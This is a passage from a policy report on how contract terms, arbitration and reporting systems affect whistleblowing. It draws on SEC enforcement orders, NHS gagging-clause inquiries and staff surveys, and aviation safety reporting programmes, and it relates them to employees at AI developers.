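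There seems to be no study comparing the number of harassment complaints, inside companies or to the EEOC, before and after the law. National totals would be hard to interpret because the Speak Out Act, which limited NDAs in harassment cases, followed nine months later. A better test might use companies that acted before Congress did. Microsoft moved to stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration in December 2017, and Uber did so in May 2018. Their internal hotline records could show whether reports rose relative to similar companies that kept the clause, although publicity around #MeToo would still complicate the comparison.

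### From missing claims to missing reports

The hundreds of thousands of missing claims don't show that employees failed to report dangers to their employers. An employee might have told her manager about a problem, lost her job and then failed to find a lawyer. In that case arbitration has deprived her of a remedy, but it hasn't kept the company from hearing about the danger.

Many employees also don't know that they have agreed to arbitrate. The legal scholar Zev Eigen interviewed workers at Circuit City, an electronics retailer whose arbitration policy had been the subject of a well-known Supreme Court case a few years earlier. Most were unaware that they had signed an arbitration agreement or didn't understand what it meant. As with the freelance recruiters' non-competes, a clause that employees don't remember can't deter them from raising a concern.

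The best reason to expect arbitration to affect reporting is the earlier finding that workplaces became safer when state courts protected workers from retaliatory firing. If arbitration makes retaliation cheaper for employers, it could undo part of that benefit. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on a study of injuries rather than reporting, and on uncertain estimates of how much arbitration weakens workers' legal remedy.

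Mandatory arbitration probably has little effect on internal reporting at first. An employee who mentions a worrying test result to her manager is unlikely to be thinking about where she would sue him. Arbitration matters more once he has dismissed her concern and she is considering escalating it, because by then she may fear for her job and may have asked a lawyer about her chances.

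## Silencing terms found in finance by the US securities regulator

Economists who studied NDAs and arbitration rarely saw the contracts. The SEC can demand to see them, and since 2015 it has published orders describing the terms companies made people sign. The companies include investment firms, but also an engineering contractor and a shoe retailer. The orders concern external reports because the rule they enforce protects only communication with the SEC.

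### Rule 21F-17

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 to support the award programme that Dodd-Frank created. Under the rule, which The National Law Review reproduces, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The ban includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to do so, with an exception for certain information from a lawyer's work for a client.

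A company can break the rule without carrying out a threat, and the SEC doesn't have to find anyone who kept quiet. The rule also covers private companies, and the law firm Goodwin (2023) describes an order against one. This matters for AI because the leading start-ups grew large before listing on a stock exchange, and it helps explain why whistleblowers could complain to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024.

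The protection is narrow in other ways. The rule would prohibit a contract that forbade Ruth to tell the SEC that her company had misled investors about a model's safety. It wouldn't help her if the contract forbade her to warn a safety agency about a dangerous model and the company had misled no investors, or if her manager ordered her not to take the concern to the board.

### Digital Realty and the people who only told their boss

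Rule 21F-17 covers attempts to block a report. An employee who loses her job for reporting must instead rely on the retaliation sections of Dodd-Frank or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and her protection can depend on whom she told.

Paul Somers was a vice-president at Digital Realty, a company that owns data centres. By his account, he told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him soon afterwards. He sued under Dodd-Frank, although he had not contacted the SEC.

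Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation. But its section on retaliation also refers to disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, many of which are internal. The SEC had therefore interpreted the section as covering people who had reported only inside their company. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this interpretation because Congress's definition of "whistleblower" applied to the whole section, so Somers had no claim under Dodd-Frank.

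| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | People who reported a possible securities violation to the SEC | Mainly employees of listed companies and their contractors |
| Internal report only | No protection | Protection if the concern is about certain frauds or a breach of SEC rules |
| Where the claim starts | Federal court | The Labor Department, with a right to go to court if it takes more than 180 days |
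| Lost pay | Double | Single |

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the report to the SEC has to be in writing. An analyst who lost $200,000 in pay after reporting fraud to her manager might recover that amount under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she had also written to the SEC beforehand, she might recover $400,000 under Dodd-Frank, even if the company fired her only for what she told her manager. At a private company, she might have no federal claim without the letter to the SEC.

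The ruling therefore gives a well-advised employee a reason to contact the regulator before she talks to her boss. It is unclear whether many employees act on this reason. The share of SEC award recipients who had first reported internally was still high in 2020 and 2021, but awards usually come years after the tip, so many of those recipients had probably chosen whom to tell first by the time of the ruling.

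*Digital Realty* also limited what the SEC could do for people who report only internally. The SEC brought its first case over retaliation for an internal report in December 2016, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Settles Two More Whistleblower Protection Cases* (2017). Since *Digital Realty*, it can bring such a case only if the employee also contacted the SEC. GAO reports that the SEC had brought only five retaliation cases in total by November 2024. The SEC can fine a company for retaliation but can't give employees their jobs back.

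OSHA, part of the Labor Department, can order employers to reinstate workers under some of the more than 20 laws it enforces, including Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2023, under all these laws combined, it found reasonable cause in only 23 cases to believe that an employer had retaliated, while 868 complaints ended in a settlement.

### The terms at fault

The table sorts the best-known cases by the main term the SEC objected to.

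| Term | Company and year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from company lawyers before talking to outsiders | KBR, 2015 | $130,000 |
| Non-disparagement clause that covered regulators | NeuStar, 2016 | $180,000 |
| Waiver of whistleblower awards | BlueLinx, 2016 | $265,000 |
| | Seven listed companies, 2024 | $3.04 million combined |
| | Foot Locker, 2026 | $148,000 |
| Statement that the employee has filed no complaint | D. E. Shaw, 2023 | $10 million |
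| | GQG Partners, 2024 | $500,000 |
| | Two Sigma, 2025 | $90 million, including other violations |

The SEC announced its first such case, against the Houston engineering company KBR, in *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015). In some internal investigations, KBR had witnesses sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. Companies have a reasonable interest in keeping an investigation quiet, for example to stop witnesses from coordinating their stories. But a witness who had to ask KBR's lawyers for permission to contact the SEC could no longer contact it anonymously, and the lawyers would have time to prepare.

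This case comes closest to internal reporting, because an internal investigation often starts with an employee's concern. An employee who expects an interview and a warning about dismissal after raising a problem might not raise it. The SEC addressed only the effect on reports to itself. KBR amended the statement to let staff report to federal agencies without asking anyone for permission.

The technology company NeuStar used severance agreements that barred former employees from any communication with the SEC or other regulators that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company, according to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016). A former employee who broke this clause could lose all but $100 of their severance pay. At least 246 departing employees signed such agreements between 2011 and 2015, according to the law firm Constantine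 Cannon (2016), so the SEC's penalty came to about $730 per employee.

The NeuStar agreement contained a clawback for speaking that applied to severance pay instead of equity. In the earlier inequality, E would have been $49,900 for someone with $50,000 in severance. *SEC Continues to Protect Against Use of Severance Agreements to Impede Whistleblowers* explains that the SEC knew of no attempt to enforce the clause but concluded that it had impeded at least one former employee. One person is very little evidence, but this is an official finding that a clause had an effect without any known enforcement.

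Award waivers work differently because they leave people free to report. BlueLinx combined one with a restrictive confidentiality clause, according to Proskauer's *SEC Penalizes Company for Severance Language Purportedly Impeding Complaints*. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) reproduces a clearer example. Foot Locker's exit agreement told departing employees that they could file a charge with the SEC or take part in an investigation, but required them to give up any resulting award. About 148 people signed it between 2020 and 2024, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, who are among those most likely to notice false accounts.

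If a tip led the SEC to collect $20 million, the award would be between $2 million and $6 million. A Foot Locker employee who signed for, say, $40,000 in severance gave up the chance of such an award. In the inequality, a waiver lowers b for an external report but doesn't change the costs. It would hardly affect Ruth, since nobody pays an award for a warning about a danger that breaks no law. But the agreement shows that the sentence after a carve-out can remove much of its value.

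### Signing that no complaint exists

To receive deferred pay, departing employees of the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw had to sign a statement affirming that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, according to the SEC (2023). The firm's employment contracts also banned employees from disclosing confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC.

Suppose a trader with $400,000 in deferred pay has already written to the SEC. If she signs, she gives the firm a false statement it could later use against her. If she refuses, she loses the money and the firm can guess why. A colleague who has reported nothing can sign honestly, but if he knows about the statement while he still works there, he knows that reporting could cost him his deferred pay. Ruth would face the same problem if an AI developer attached such a statement to her vested equity.

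D. E. Shaw told its staff in 2017 that they were free to contact regulators, Goodwin notes. According to the SEC order, it repeated this every year but didn't revise the employment contracts until April 2019 or the exit statement until July 2023, after the investigation had begun. An employee who heard the policy and then read the exit statement would have had to guess which applied. Ruth's company, in the earlier example, similarly promised not to use a clause but kept it in the contract. D. E. Shaw's penalty was more than twenty times the previous highest under the rule, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*.

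GQG Partners, an investment adviser, reached a settlement with a former employee that required the person to affirm that they had not reported possible violations to the government. The former employee also had to promise to withdraw any statement that might support an investigation. GQG also had 12 job candidates sign NDAs that barred them from volunteering confidential information to government agencies.

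Two Sigma, another hedge fund manager, put a no-complaint statement in its exit agreements. The $90 million it paid also covered its failure to deal with weaknesses in its investment models, so the amount doesn't show how seriously the SEC took the exit term. Employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, so the difficulty was getting the firm to address them, which it didn't do until August 2023.

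Settlements of retaliation claims can also contain silencing terms. OSHA told GAO that it won't approve a settlement that restricts future reports to the government, and that it continues its investigation if the parties insist on such a restriction. OSHA offers the parties a template that protects the right to report. This safeguard works only when an agency sees the agreement, which it normally wouldn't if Ruth and her employer settled privately.

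### The record penalty was about clients

According to GAO, the highest penalty the SEC had imposed for impeding reports was $18 million. The SEC's annual report for 2024 shows that the case involved agreements with clients, not employees. J.P. Morgan Securities had settled disputes with hundreds of advisory clients and brokerage customers, and the agreements let them answer questions from the SEC but not contact it on their own initiative.

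The SEC brought 11 actions under the rule in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, more than double the year before. Eight concerned terms for employees or job candidates. The other three were the J.P. Morgan case, a $240,000 case over an advisory group's agreements with 11 retail clients, and a lawsuit against a man accused of helping to run a Ponzi scheme. He had allegedly offered to help two investors recover their money if they retracted their statements to the authorities. D. E. Shaw's $10 million was the largest penalty the SEC had imposed up to that point solely for terms in employees' agreements.

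The seven listed companies in the 2024 group paid very different amounts. Acadia Healthcare paid $1,386,000, while Smart for Life, a much smaller company, paid $19,500. Even Acadia's payment was probably modest for a hospital operator, and it went to the government rather than to the people who had signed the agreements.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reports. The pace then seems to have dropped sharply. Two Sigma settled in January 2025, in the last days of Gary Gensler's term as SEC chair. The first such case under his successor, Paul Atkins, was Foot Locker in May 2026, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). The SEC called 2024 a "blockbuster year" in its whistleblower report for that year and gave these cases their own section, but left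 them out of the 2025 report.

The SEC's enforcement activity has declined overall. It brought 456 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2025, the lowest number in at least 20 years, according to Sidley's *SEC Enforcement FY2025 Results Signal Shift in Priorities*. The SEC (2026) reports 348 for fiscal 2026. The agency lost hundreds of enforcement staff over two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*.

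Total awards also fell, from more than $255 million in fiscal 2024 to about $60 million in 2025, although the number of recipients barely changed. The 2024 total included a single $98 million award to two people, which explains part of the drop. Still, a potential whistleblower who follows the news might now expect a smaller reward and a slower response from the SEC.

The Foot Locker case shows that the current leadership accepts the SEC's broad interpretation of the rule, including the idea that a company can break it while explicitly allowing people to report. The law firm Troutman also interprets the case as a sign that the rule remains a priority under both administrations, but one case in more than a year is weak support for that.

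### Punishing words

Critics object that the SEC punishes companies for wording that has hurt nobody. A commentator in The National Law Review calls the rule "outrageously broad" and points out that, read literally, it would stop an airline from delaying a whistleblower's flight to a meeting with the SEC. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the SEC acted against Foot Locker without any apparent fraud or harm to investors.

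The Foot Locker case supports the critics' argument. The company had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it, but it missed some templates, so the wording remained for another three months. *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026), from Freshfields lawyers who advise companies, argues that the SEC is "over-enforcing" rules like this one because violations are easy to find and prove. It also argues that the rules are unbalanced because the government can cut the awards it pays, while a company may not restrict them at all.

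The practical defence of the rule is that the SEC could hardly ever act if it had to produce someone who had kept quiet, because such people rarely come forward. Companies can also comply cheaply by adding a clear carve-out and deleting any waiver. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates that Foot Locker's penalty was only $1,000 per agreement. The critics' objection seems stronger as a warning about the statistics than as an argument against the rule, because a count of violations measures how companies draft their contracts, not how many reports those contracts prevented.

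Troutman points out that the companies have all settled, so no judge has decided whether the SEC is right that the disputed terms impede people. A company facing a $148,000 penalty has little reason to spend more than that on a trial, and Foot Locker didn't have to admit the SEC's findings when it settled.

### Did anyone keep quiet?

The orders are good evidence that companies used these terms, in some cases more than a decade after the SEC banned them. They can't show how common the terms were, because the SEC chose which companies to investigate and didn't publish a sample of contracts that it found acceptable.

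Except for NeuStar, the SEC's cases offer little evidence that the terms silenced anyone. The SEC found no apparent case in which KBR had stopped someone from contacting it, and knew of nobody whom Foot Locker's waiver had deterred. Its summary of the 2024 cases describes the terms but does not identify an employee who stayed silent because of them. This does not show that the terms were harmless, since the SEC would usually learn about a silenced employee only if that person later came forward.

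Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, have seen the problem more directly because they approach potential witnesses themselves. They told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. Others talked only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers. GAO gives no numbers, but the officials' account is more persuasive than a general opinion about chilling effects because it describes how people responded to real requests.

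Most of the specialists GAO interviewed also said that unclear NDAs deter people from reporting. But several of their organisations exist to help whistleblowers, so these specialists may mainly meet people whose employers treated them badly.

Besides discussing contract wording, the specialists wanted companies to have confidential internal reporting channels and to visibly discipline managers who retaliate. Two organisations warned that employers can often monitor staff communications and find evidence of a report. One specialist described companies that put a known retaliator in charge of receiving concerns. An employee at such a company would have good reason to keep quiet even if her contract contained a perfectly worded carve-out.

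## Inquiries and staff surveys on gagging clauses in healthcare

In England's National Health Service (NHS), auditors and inquiries read contracts and heard from the people who had signed them. The SEC also read companies' contracts but rarely heard from the signers. The government then told hospitals to change the wording of their exit agreements, and large surveys have tracked whether staff feel safe raising concerns. Most of the survey evidence is about internal reports, often about risks to patients, while the disputed clauses mainly restrict external reports and public disclosures by former staff.

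### A law that voids the clause

In Britain, a "gagging clause" is a contract term that seems to stop someone from revealing wrongdoing at work. Parliament dealt with such terms in 1998 by adding section 43J to the Employment Rights Act. *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), the current text, makes any term "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The section covers employment contracts and settlement agreements, the British equivalent of exit agreements.

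A disclosure can qualify for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it tends to show, for example, a crime or a danger to someone's health or safety. Since 2013 the worker must also believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Because a danger alone can be enough, British law avoids the gap that Ruth faces in California. If she worked in London, as many Google DeepMind staff do, a warning that a model could help someone make a weapon might qualify even if the company had broken no law.

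The protection also depends on whom she tells. Protect, a whistleblowing charity that calls section 43J "not a magic bullet", explains in its guide *43J* that there are separate legal tests for telling an employer, a regulator or the media, and that the test for the media is generally much harder to meet.

Suppose a doctor accepts £50,000 to leave a hospital and later tells a regulator about unsafe staffing. If the hospital demands its money back, she can use section 43J as a defence, but only if her disclosure was a protected one. She has to judge this before she speaks. Nobody had tested the protection in court when auditors looked into the question in 2013, and many workers didn't know it existed. In a YouGov poll in June 2011, 21 percent of respondents thought whistleblowers had no legal protection and 56 percent didn't know whether they had any. In the earlier inequality, section 43J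 should reduce q to zero for protected disclosures, but only for people who know about it and are confident that it applies to them.

### Mid Staffordshire and the auditors

Gagging clauses became a national issue after the scandal at Stafford Hospital, where patients suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis took oral evidence from more than 160 witnesses and reported in February 2013. Some staff had reported concerns internally, including Helene Donnelly, an emergency department nurse who had filed around a hundred incident reports with little result. Francis recommended banning gagging and non-disparagement clauses that limited, or appeared to limit, disclosures about patient safety. But no clause had stopped Donnelly from reporting internally, and her managers already had the information they needed to act.

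Four months later, the National Audit Office published *Confidentiality clauses and special severance payments* (2013). It had asked four government departments for 72 settlement agreements and was able to review 50, including 12 from the health sector. Nearly all required the agreement itself to be kept secret, and 23 contained a non-disparagement clause. None would have removed a person's right to make a protected disclosure, but only six, all from the health sector, stated this.

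The auditors chose the sample deliberately and warned that the results might not apply to other agreements. They couldn't find out how many agreements existed, because the departments didn't keep count. The nearest substitute was a list of 1,053 special severance payments that the Treasury had approved across government in three years. The median payment was £15,000.

They also spoke to people who had signed or refused to sign such agreements, whom they found through a whistleblowing charity and a campaign group. These people were not typical of employees who leave with a settlement, but their accounts help explain how a void clause can still deter people from speaking out. One was a consultant at a local NHS body who warned senior managers in 2006 that understaffing and poor record keeping were endangering patients. The following year a child known to be at risk died after seeing a temporary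 doctor there, and the consultant believed that better records might have prevented the death.

The NHS body offered the consultant £80,000 to leave and later raised this to £120,000, with a warning that the alternative was dismissal. The draft agreement exempted protected disclosures, but it also contained a non-disparagement clause and required the consultant to return all documents. The NHS body also wanted a separate signed statement that it had dealt with every concern. The consultant refused to sign, and the employer apologised in 2011 after an independent investigation.

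This carve-out would have let the consultant contact a regulator, but the consultant would have had no documents and would have signed a statement contradicting the complaint. The carve-out met the legal requirement, but the other terms would therefore have lowered p, the chance that an external report would change anything.

### What the government changed in 2013

The Department of Health had reminded employers of the law in 1999 and 2010, and in March 2013 the health secretary and the NHS chief executive wrote to NHS bodies about it. In April, NHS Employers, a membership organisation, issued new guidance that called for every settlement agreement to state that the employee could still raise concerns about patient safety. The regulator of the more independent hospital trusts began asking those trusts to confirm that their agreements included this statement before it considered a special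 severance payment.

In practice, this was closer to a compulsory exception to gagging clauses than to the ban that politicians and newspapers often described. Hospitals could still keep settlement terms secret and forbid criticism. The National Audit Office noticed that from January 2013 hospitals began promising in their payment requests not to restrict whistleblowing, but it couldn't check whether they kept those promises in the final agreements.

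Members of Parliament took a harsher view than the auditors. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, heard what it called shocking examples of public money going to people who had raised concerns about patient or child safety, according to Public Finance's *Secret severance deals ‘cover up failure’, say MPs*. The auditors' sample doesn't contradict this, because an employer can use a lawful agreement to pay a critic to leave quietly.

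Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that from some time in 2027, Parliament's new law will void terms that stop workers from talking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. The law won't apply to existing agreements, and it adds no protection for a nurse who is worried about patient safety.

### Fear and futility

The government asked Francis to return to the subject in 2014. His Freedom to Speak Up Review (2015) received written evidence from more than 600 individuals and 43 organisations, and he and his team met over 300 people. Independent researchers also surveyed staff and received more than 19,500 responses.

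Francis concluded that two reasons for silence stood out. People feared what speaking up would do to them and their careers, and they thought nobody would act. These reasons correspond to c and p, respectively, in the inequality. He found no recent settlement agreement that unlawfully prevented a protected disclosure, but he called some of the restrictions "unnecessarily draconian" and could see why people might think they were gagged. At the review's seminars, some participants believed that an employer could seek damages or reclaim the settlement money even after a disclosure in the public interest.

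The full report, reproduced by the health professions regulator HCPC (2015), gives more detail from the survey. Staff who had a concern tended to tell their line manager first. Most hospital staff who reported internally didn't then go outside the organisation, and those who did seem to have done so only after losing hope that it would act. As far as staff knew, only about half of the concerns were investigated. Of the 1,855 hospital staff who answered a question about the outcome of an investigation, 27 percent said nobody had told them what it was.

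Most hospital staff who had raised a concern did not report victimisation, but 1,050 did. Managers were more likely to ignore or victimise someone who raised a concern than to praise them, while colleagues were more supportive. Most staff agreed that people would be more likely to raise concerns if they could do so anonymously.

The written evidence came overwhelmingly from people with bad experiences, since someone whose manager had fixed the problem had little reason to write to an inquiry. The survey is a better guide, though staff with strong feelings were probably also more likely to answer it. Neither source shows how many people stayed silent because of a contract. The survey figures do support the claim about futility, because they describe what happened to ordinary internal reports, most of which never led to a settlement.

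### Whether staff became more willing to speak

Staff confidence in raising concerns shows no sign of lasting improvement since 2013, although it should have risen if the new wording had made a large difference. In the 2013 NHS Staff Survey, 72 percent of respondents were confident that it was safe to raise a concern. In the 2025 survey, about 71 percent said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning, and 55 percent were confident that their organisation would address them. The charity describes both results as fairly consistent over the last five years. The question may have changed a little since 2013.

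The survey also includes a broader question about raising any concern at work. Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* reports that 60.3 percent felt safe to speak up in 2025, down from 61.8 percent the year before. The share confident that their organisation would address the concern fell from 49.5 to 47.6 percent. The previous year, in *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), the National Guardian's Office had described confidence as having plateaued.

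The office resulted from the 2015 review, in which Francis proposed that each NHS organisation appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, independent of line management, who takes concerns from staff and has direct access to the chief executive. A case brought to a guardian is an internal report, so the records of these cases are more relevant here than almost any other source. The figures below come from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026).

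| Year to March | Cases | About patient safety or quality | Anonymous | Person reports harm for speaking up | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,087 | 32.0% | 17.7% | 5.1% | no data |
| 2020 | 16,199 | 23.0% | 12.6% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2022 | 20,362 | 18.8% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2024 | 32,167 | 18.7% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2025 | 38,158 | 17.8% | 11.6% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
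| 2026 | 37,770 | 17.5% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Cases rose more than fivefold in eight years, while those about patient safety or quality nearly tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618. Some of the growth came from organisations other than hospital trusts joining the scheme, but cases at the trusts alone more than doubled after 2020. The last column covers only people who gave feedback, and in the latest year their number equalled just over a quarter of the cases. The share who would not speak up again stayed close to 3 percent, but the share who didn't know rose from 6.5 percent in 2020 to 14.3 percent.

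More guardian cases could mean that staff had become braver, that more of them had heard of the guardians, that more things were going wrong, or that people had stopped trusting their managers. GSL's *Turning data into intelligence*, a report that appears to come from a provider of guardian services, found fewer guardian cases where staff had a better opinion of the speaking-up culture. People who get a good response from their supervisor may not need a guardian. In Stubben and Welch's data on American hotlines, however, heavier use seemed to be a good sign.

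Neither the survey nor the guardian data can isolate the effect of contract wording. The 2013 guidance went to the whole NHS at about the same time, which left no comparison group, and the guardian figures begin only in 2017. Within a few years, hospitals also acquired a legal duty to tell patients about serious mistakes, a tougher inspection system and the guardians, and then went through a pandemic. Settlement agreements also directly affect few people. Even if all 1,053 payments on the Treasury's list had gone to NHS staff, that would have been about 350 a year in a workforce of more than a million. A carve-out could therefore have helped many of those who signed without noticeably changing the national average.

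Only half of the health agreements the auditors reviewed in 2013 contained an explicit carve-out, so some employers must have adopted it earlier than others. Researchers could do a better study by collecting old agreements and checking whether confidence rose sooner at the hospitals that adopted it first, but no one seems to have done this.

Comparisons over time will become harder. The National Guardian's Office is closing, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026), and its work is moving to healthcare providers, NHS England and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers.

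### American patients and software customers

Two kinds of American healthcare contract that are not employment contracts restrict safety information. Research on them has examined their terms but has not measured how many reports they prevented.

Some gagging clauses appear in malpractice settlements, where the person who promises silence is usually the injured patient. *Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Medical Malpractice Settlements* (Sage and colleagues, 2015) examined 124 settled claims at the University of Texas System, which self-insures 6,000 physicians. Of these settlements, 110 included non-disclosure terms. All 110 kept the amount secret, 46 percent also barred disclosure of the facts of the claim, and 26 percent barred reports to regulators. Only three specifically prohibited disparaging the doctors or hospitals.

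The terms became stricter after Texas limited malpractice lawsuits. The proportion of agreements that barred reports to regulators rose from 4 of 60 (7 percent) in earlier years to 25 of 50 (50 percent) once the reform had taken full effect. Patients may have had less bargaining power by then, but the lawyers' standard wording may also have changed, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The university had publicly committed itself to patient safety and transparency. It stopped barring reports to regulators in response to the findings, which suggests that nobody in charge had felt strongly about keeping the term.

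In a commentary on the study, Michelle Mello and Jeffrey Catalano argued that patients shouldn't have to choose between compensation and preventing harm to others. Stanford Law School's *SLS Professor Questions Secrecy of Some Medical Malpractice Settlements* reports that they wanted states to ban terms that force this choice by law, because challenging them in court puts the burden on the patient. They were willing to leave other secrecy terms, such as those about the settlement amount, open to negotiation.

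The other kind of contract was between hospitals and the suppliers of their electronic record systems. A badly designed screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong dose, and other hospitals with the same software would want to know. But some contracts treated screenshots and descriptions of faults as the supplier's confidential information. In 2015 the news site Politico obtained 11 contracts involving six large suppliers and found that all but one protected potentially large amounts of information from disclosure.

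The next year, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act. Under the Act, a supplier that wants to keep government certification for its software may no longer restrict customers from discussing matters such as usability, security and their experience with the product. Detailed rules followed in 2020. The restrictive clauses had limited what one hospital could tell another or the public, but a nurse could always report a software fault to her own manager. No one seems to have counted safety reports from before and after the change, which would show how much the clauses had kept hidden.

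### Managers and contract wording

The NHS evidence supports the view that fear of managers and a sense of futility matter more than contract wording, at least for internal reports. Most employees who mention a danger to a supervisor have never seen a settlement agreement. In the 2025 survey, the share of staff who felt secure reporting unsafe practice was about 16 percentage points higher than the share who expected their organisation to address it. Many staff therefore feel safe enough to report but doubt that it will do any good, and a contractual carve-out can't remove that doubt.

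Contract terms that encourage reporting don't seem to be enough either. Since 2010, NHS terms of employment have given staff a contractual right and duty to raise concerns about patient safety. Under those terms, employers should treat victimising a genuine whistleblower as a disciplinary matter. Five years later, Francis still heard from many people who had suffered for raising concerns. Some complained that the managers responsible had kept their jobs or even been promoted.

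The conclusion is weaker for external reports and public disclosures. The people who felt gagged had usually reported internally already, and they received the agreement when they were exhausted, short of money for lawyers and in need of a reference. Its wording could determine whether a regulator or the public heard about the danger. The agreement may also affect the staff who stay. If a colleague raises a concern and then leaves with a secret settlement, the rest of the ward does not find out whether she was right, and may assume that she lost her job for speaking up.

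NHS staff may also be unusually afraid of their managers because the NHS is close to a monopoly employer in many specialties. A surgeon who falls out with one hospital may find that others won't hire her, and several contributors to the 2015 review believed that employers had blacklisted them. Ruth has more employers to choose from, so an angry manager might worry her less. But few NHS staff have anything like her $2 million in shares, so a contract term that threatened those shares could matter more to her than any wording in a settlement agreement mattered to hospital staff.

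## Aviation agreements that protect people who report

Under NHS terms of employment, managers were not supposed to punish staff for raising concerns, but were largely left to police themselves. Many American airlines have given up some of that control by signing agreements with their employees' unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. These agreements set up Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) and limit how anyone may use a safety report against the person who filed it. An ASAP report is internal because it goes to the airline first, but a government inspector also reads it.

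### How a report moves through the programme

Suppose Daniel, an airline pilot, misreads an instruction and levels off 500 feet too low. Nobody else notices. He has probably broken a federal rule, so he could lose his job or his licence if he reports the mistake.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) explains what happens to Daniel's report if his airline has such a programme (an ASAP). He sends the report to the programme's manager, who passes it to a committee made up of an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. The committee decides whether the report qualifies, looks for the cause and may interview him. Under a 2018 law, reproduced in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, the committee starts by presuming that the report qualifies.

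The committee decides by consensus, meaning that every member can accept the result, even if some would have preferred another. If the members can't agree on a report about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept it.

Once the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against Daniel. The committee may tell him to do extra training, which should stay off his official training record. If he doesn't complete it, he loses the protection. The airline may not use his report or the committee's interviews to discipline him. This usually applies even if the committee rejects the report. The protection matters even more to a pilot who would owe the airline for training if it dismissed him.

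The committee excludes reports from protection if they appear to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The airline and the FAA may both use what the employee wrote in those reports. The committee also excludes reckless conduct and deliberate rule-breaking, except in some emergencies, and it may exclude someone who keeps making the same mistake.

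The limit on discipline also has a gap. If an air traffic controller noticed Daniel's altitude and told the airline, the airline could discipline Daniel based on what the controller said, even though it couldn't use his own report.

In the earlier inequality, an ASAP lowers c, the expected cost of retaliation. It might also raise p, the chance that the report changes anything, because an inspector sees the problem too. But the airline can reject the committee's recommendations as long as the programme records the reason. Mills (2010) found in *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships* that some committees held back a recommendation until similar reports had accumulated or something serious had happened, because they could not make management act.

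### NASA's system and the European rule

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles Airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake with the same chart. They had told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

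The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It expected pilots wouldn't confess to the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to run the system. Anyone who uses American airspace can file a report. NASA's analysts remove the names and look for hazards. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. A NASA official told Mills that the system had never revealed a reporter's identity in 34 years and about 880,000 reports.

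These are external reports, although they go to an agency with no power to punish. The waiver binds only the FAA, so if Daniel's airline found out about the mistake another way, it could still discipline him.

The European Union went further and wrote the employer's obligations into law. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report certain serious occurrences within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which must then inform the national authority. The employer may not penalise staff for what they reported, and it must consult staff representatives before adopting internal rules for applying this principle. Each country must also name a body to which employees can complain if an employer breaks the rule.

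| | ASAP | NASA's system | Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The airline, then a committee with union and FAA members | NASA | Usually the employer, then the national authority |
| Must staff report? | No | No | Yes, for listed occurrences |
| Protection from the regulator | No action on accepted reports | No penalty for inadvertent violations, under certain conditions | No proceedings over unintentional violations known only from the report, subject to criminal law |
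| Protection from the employer | No discipline based on the report | Only that NASA keeps the name secret | No penalty based on the report |
| Main exclusions | Crime, alcohol and drugs, falsification, reckless or deliberate violations | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations | Wilful misconduct, severe disregard of an obvious risk |

The European rule stays in force even if relations between a union and an airline break down, because neither can withdraw from it. But it made reporting compulsory and protected reporters at the same time, so an increase in reports wouldn't show which change caused it.

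### Reports that told the authorities something new

According to Mills, airline employees filed about 45,000 ASAP reports in 2009, while NASA received about 48,000. These figures overlap because more than 62 percent of NASA's reports from airline staff were copies of ASAP reports.

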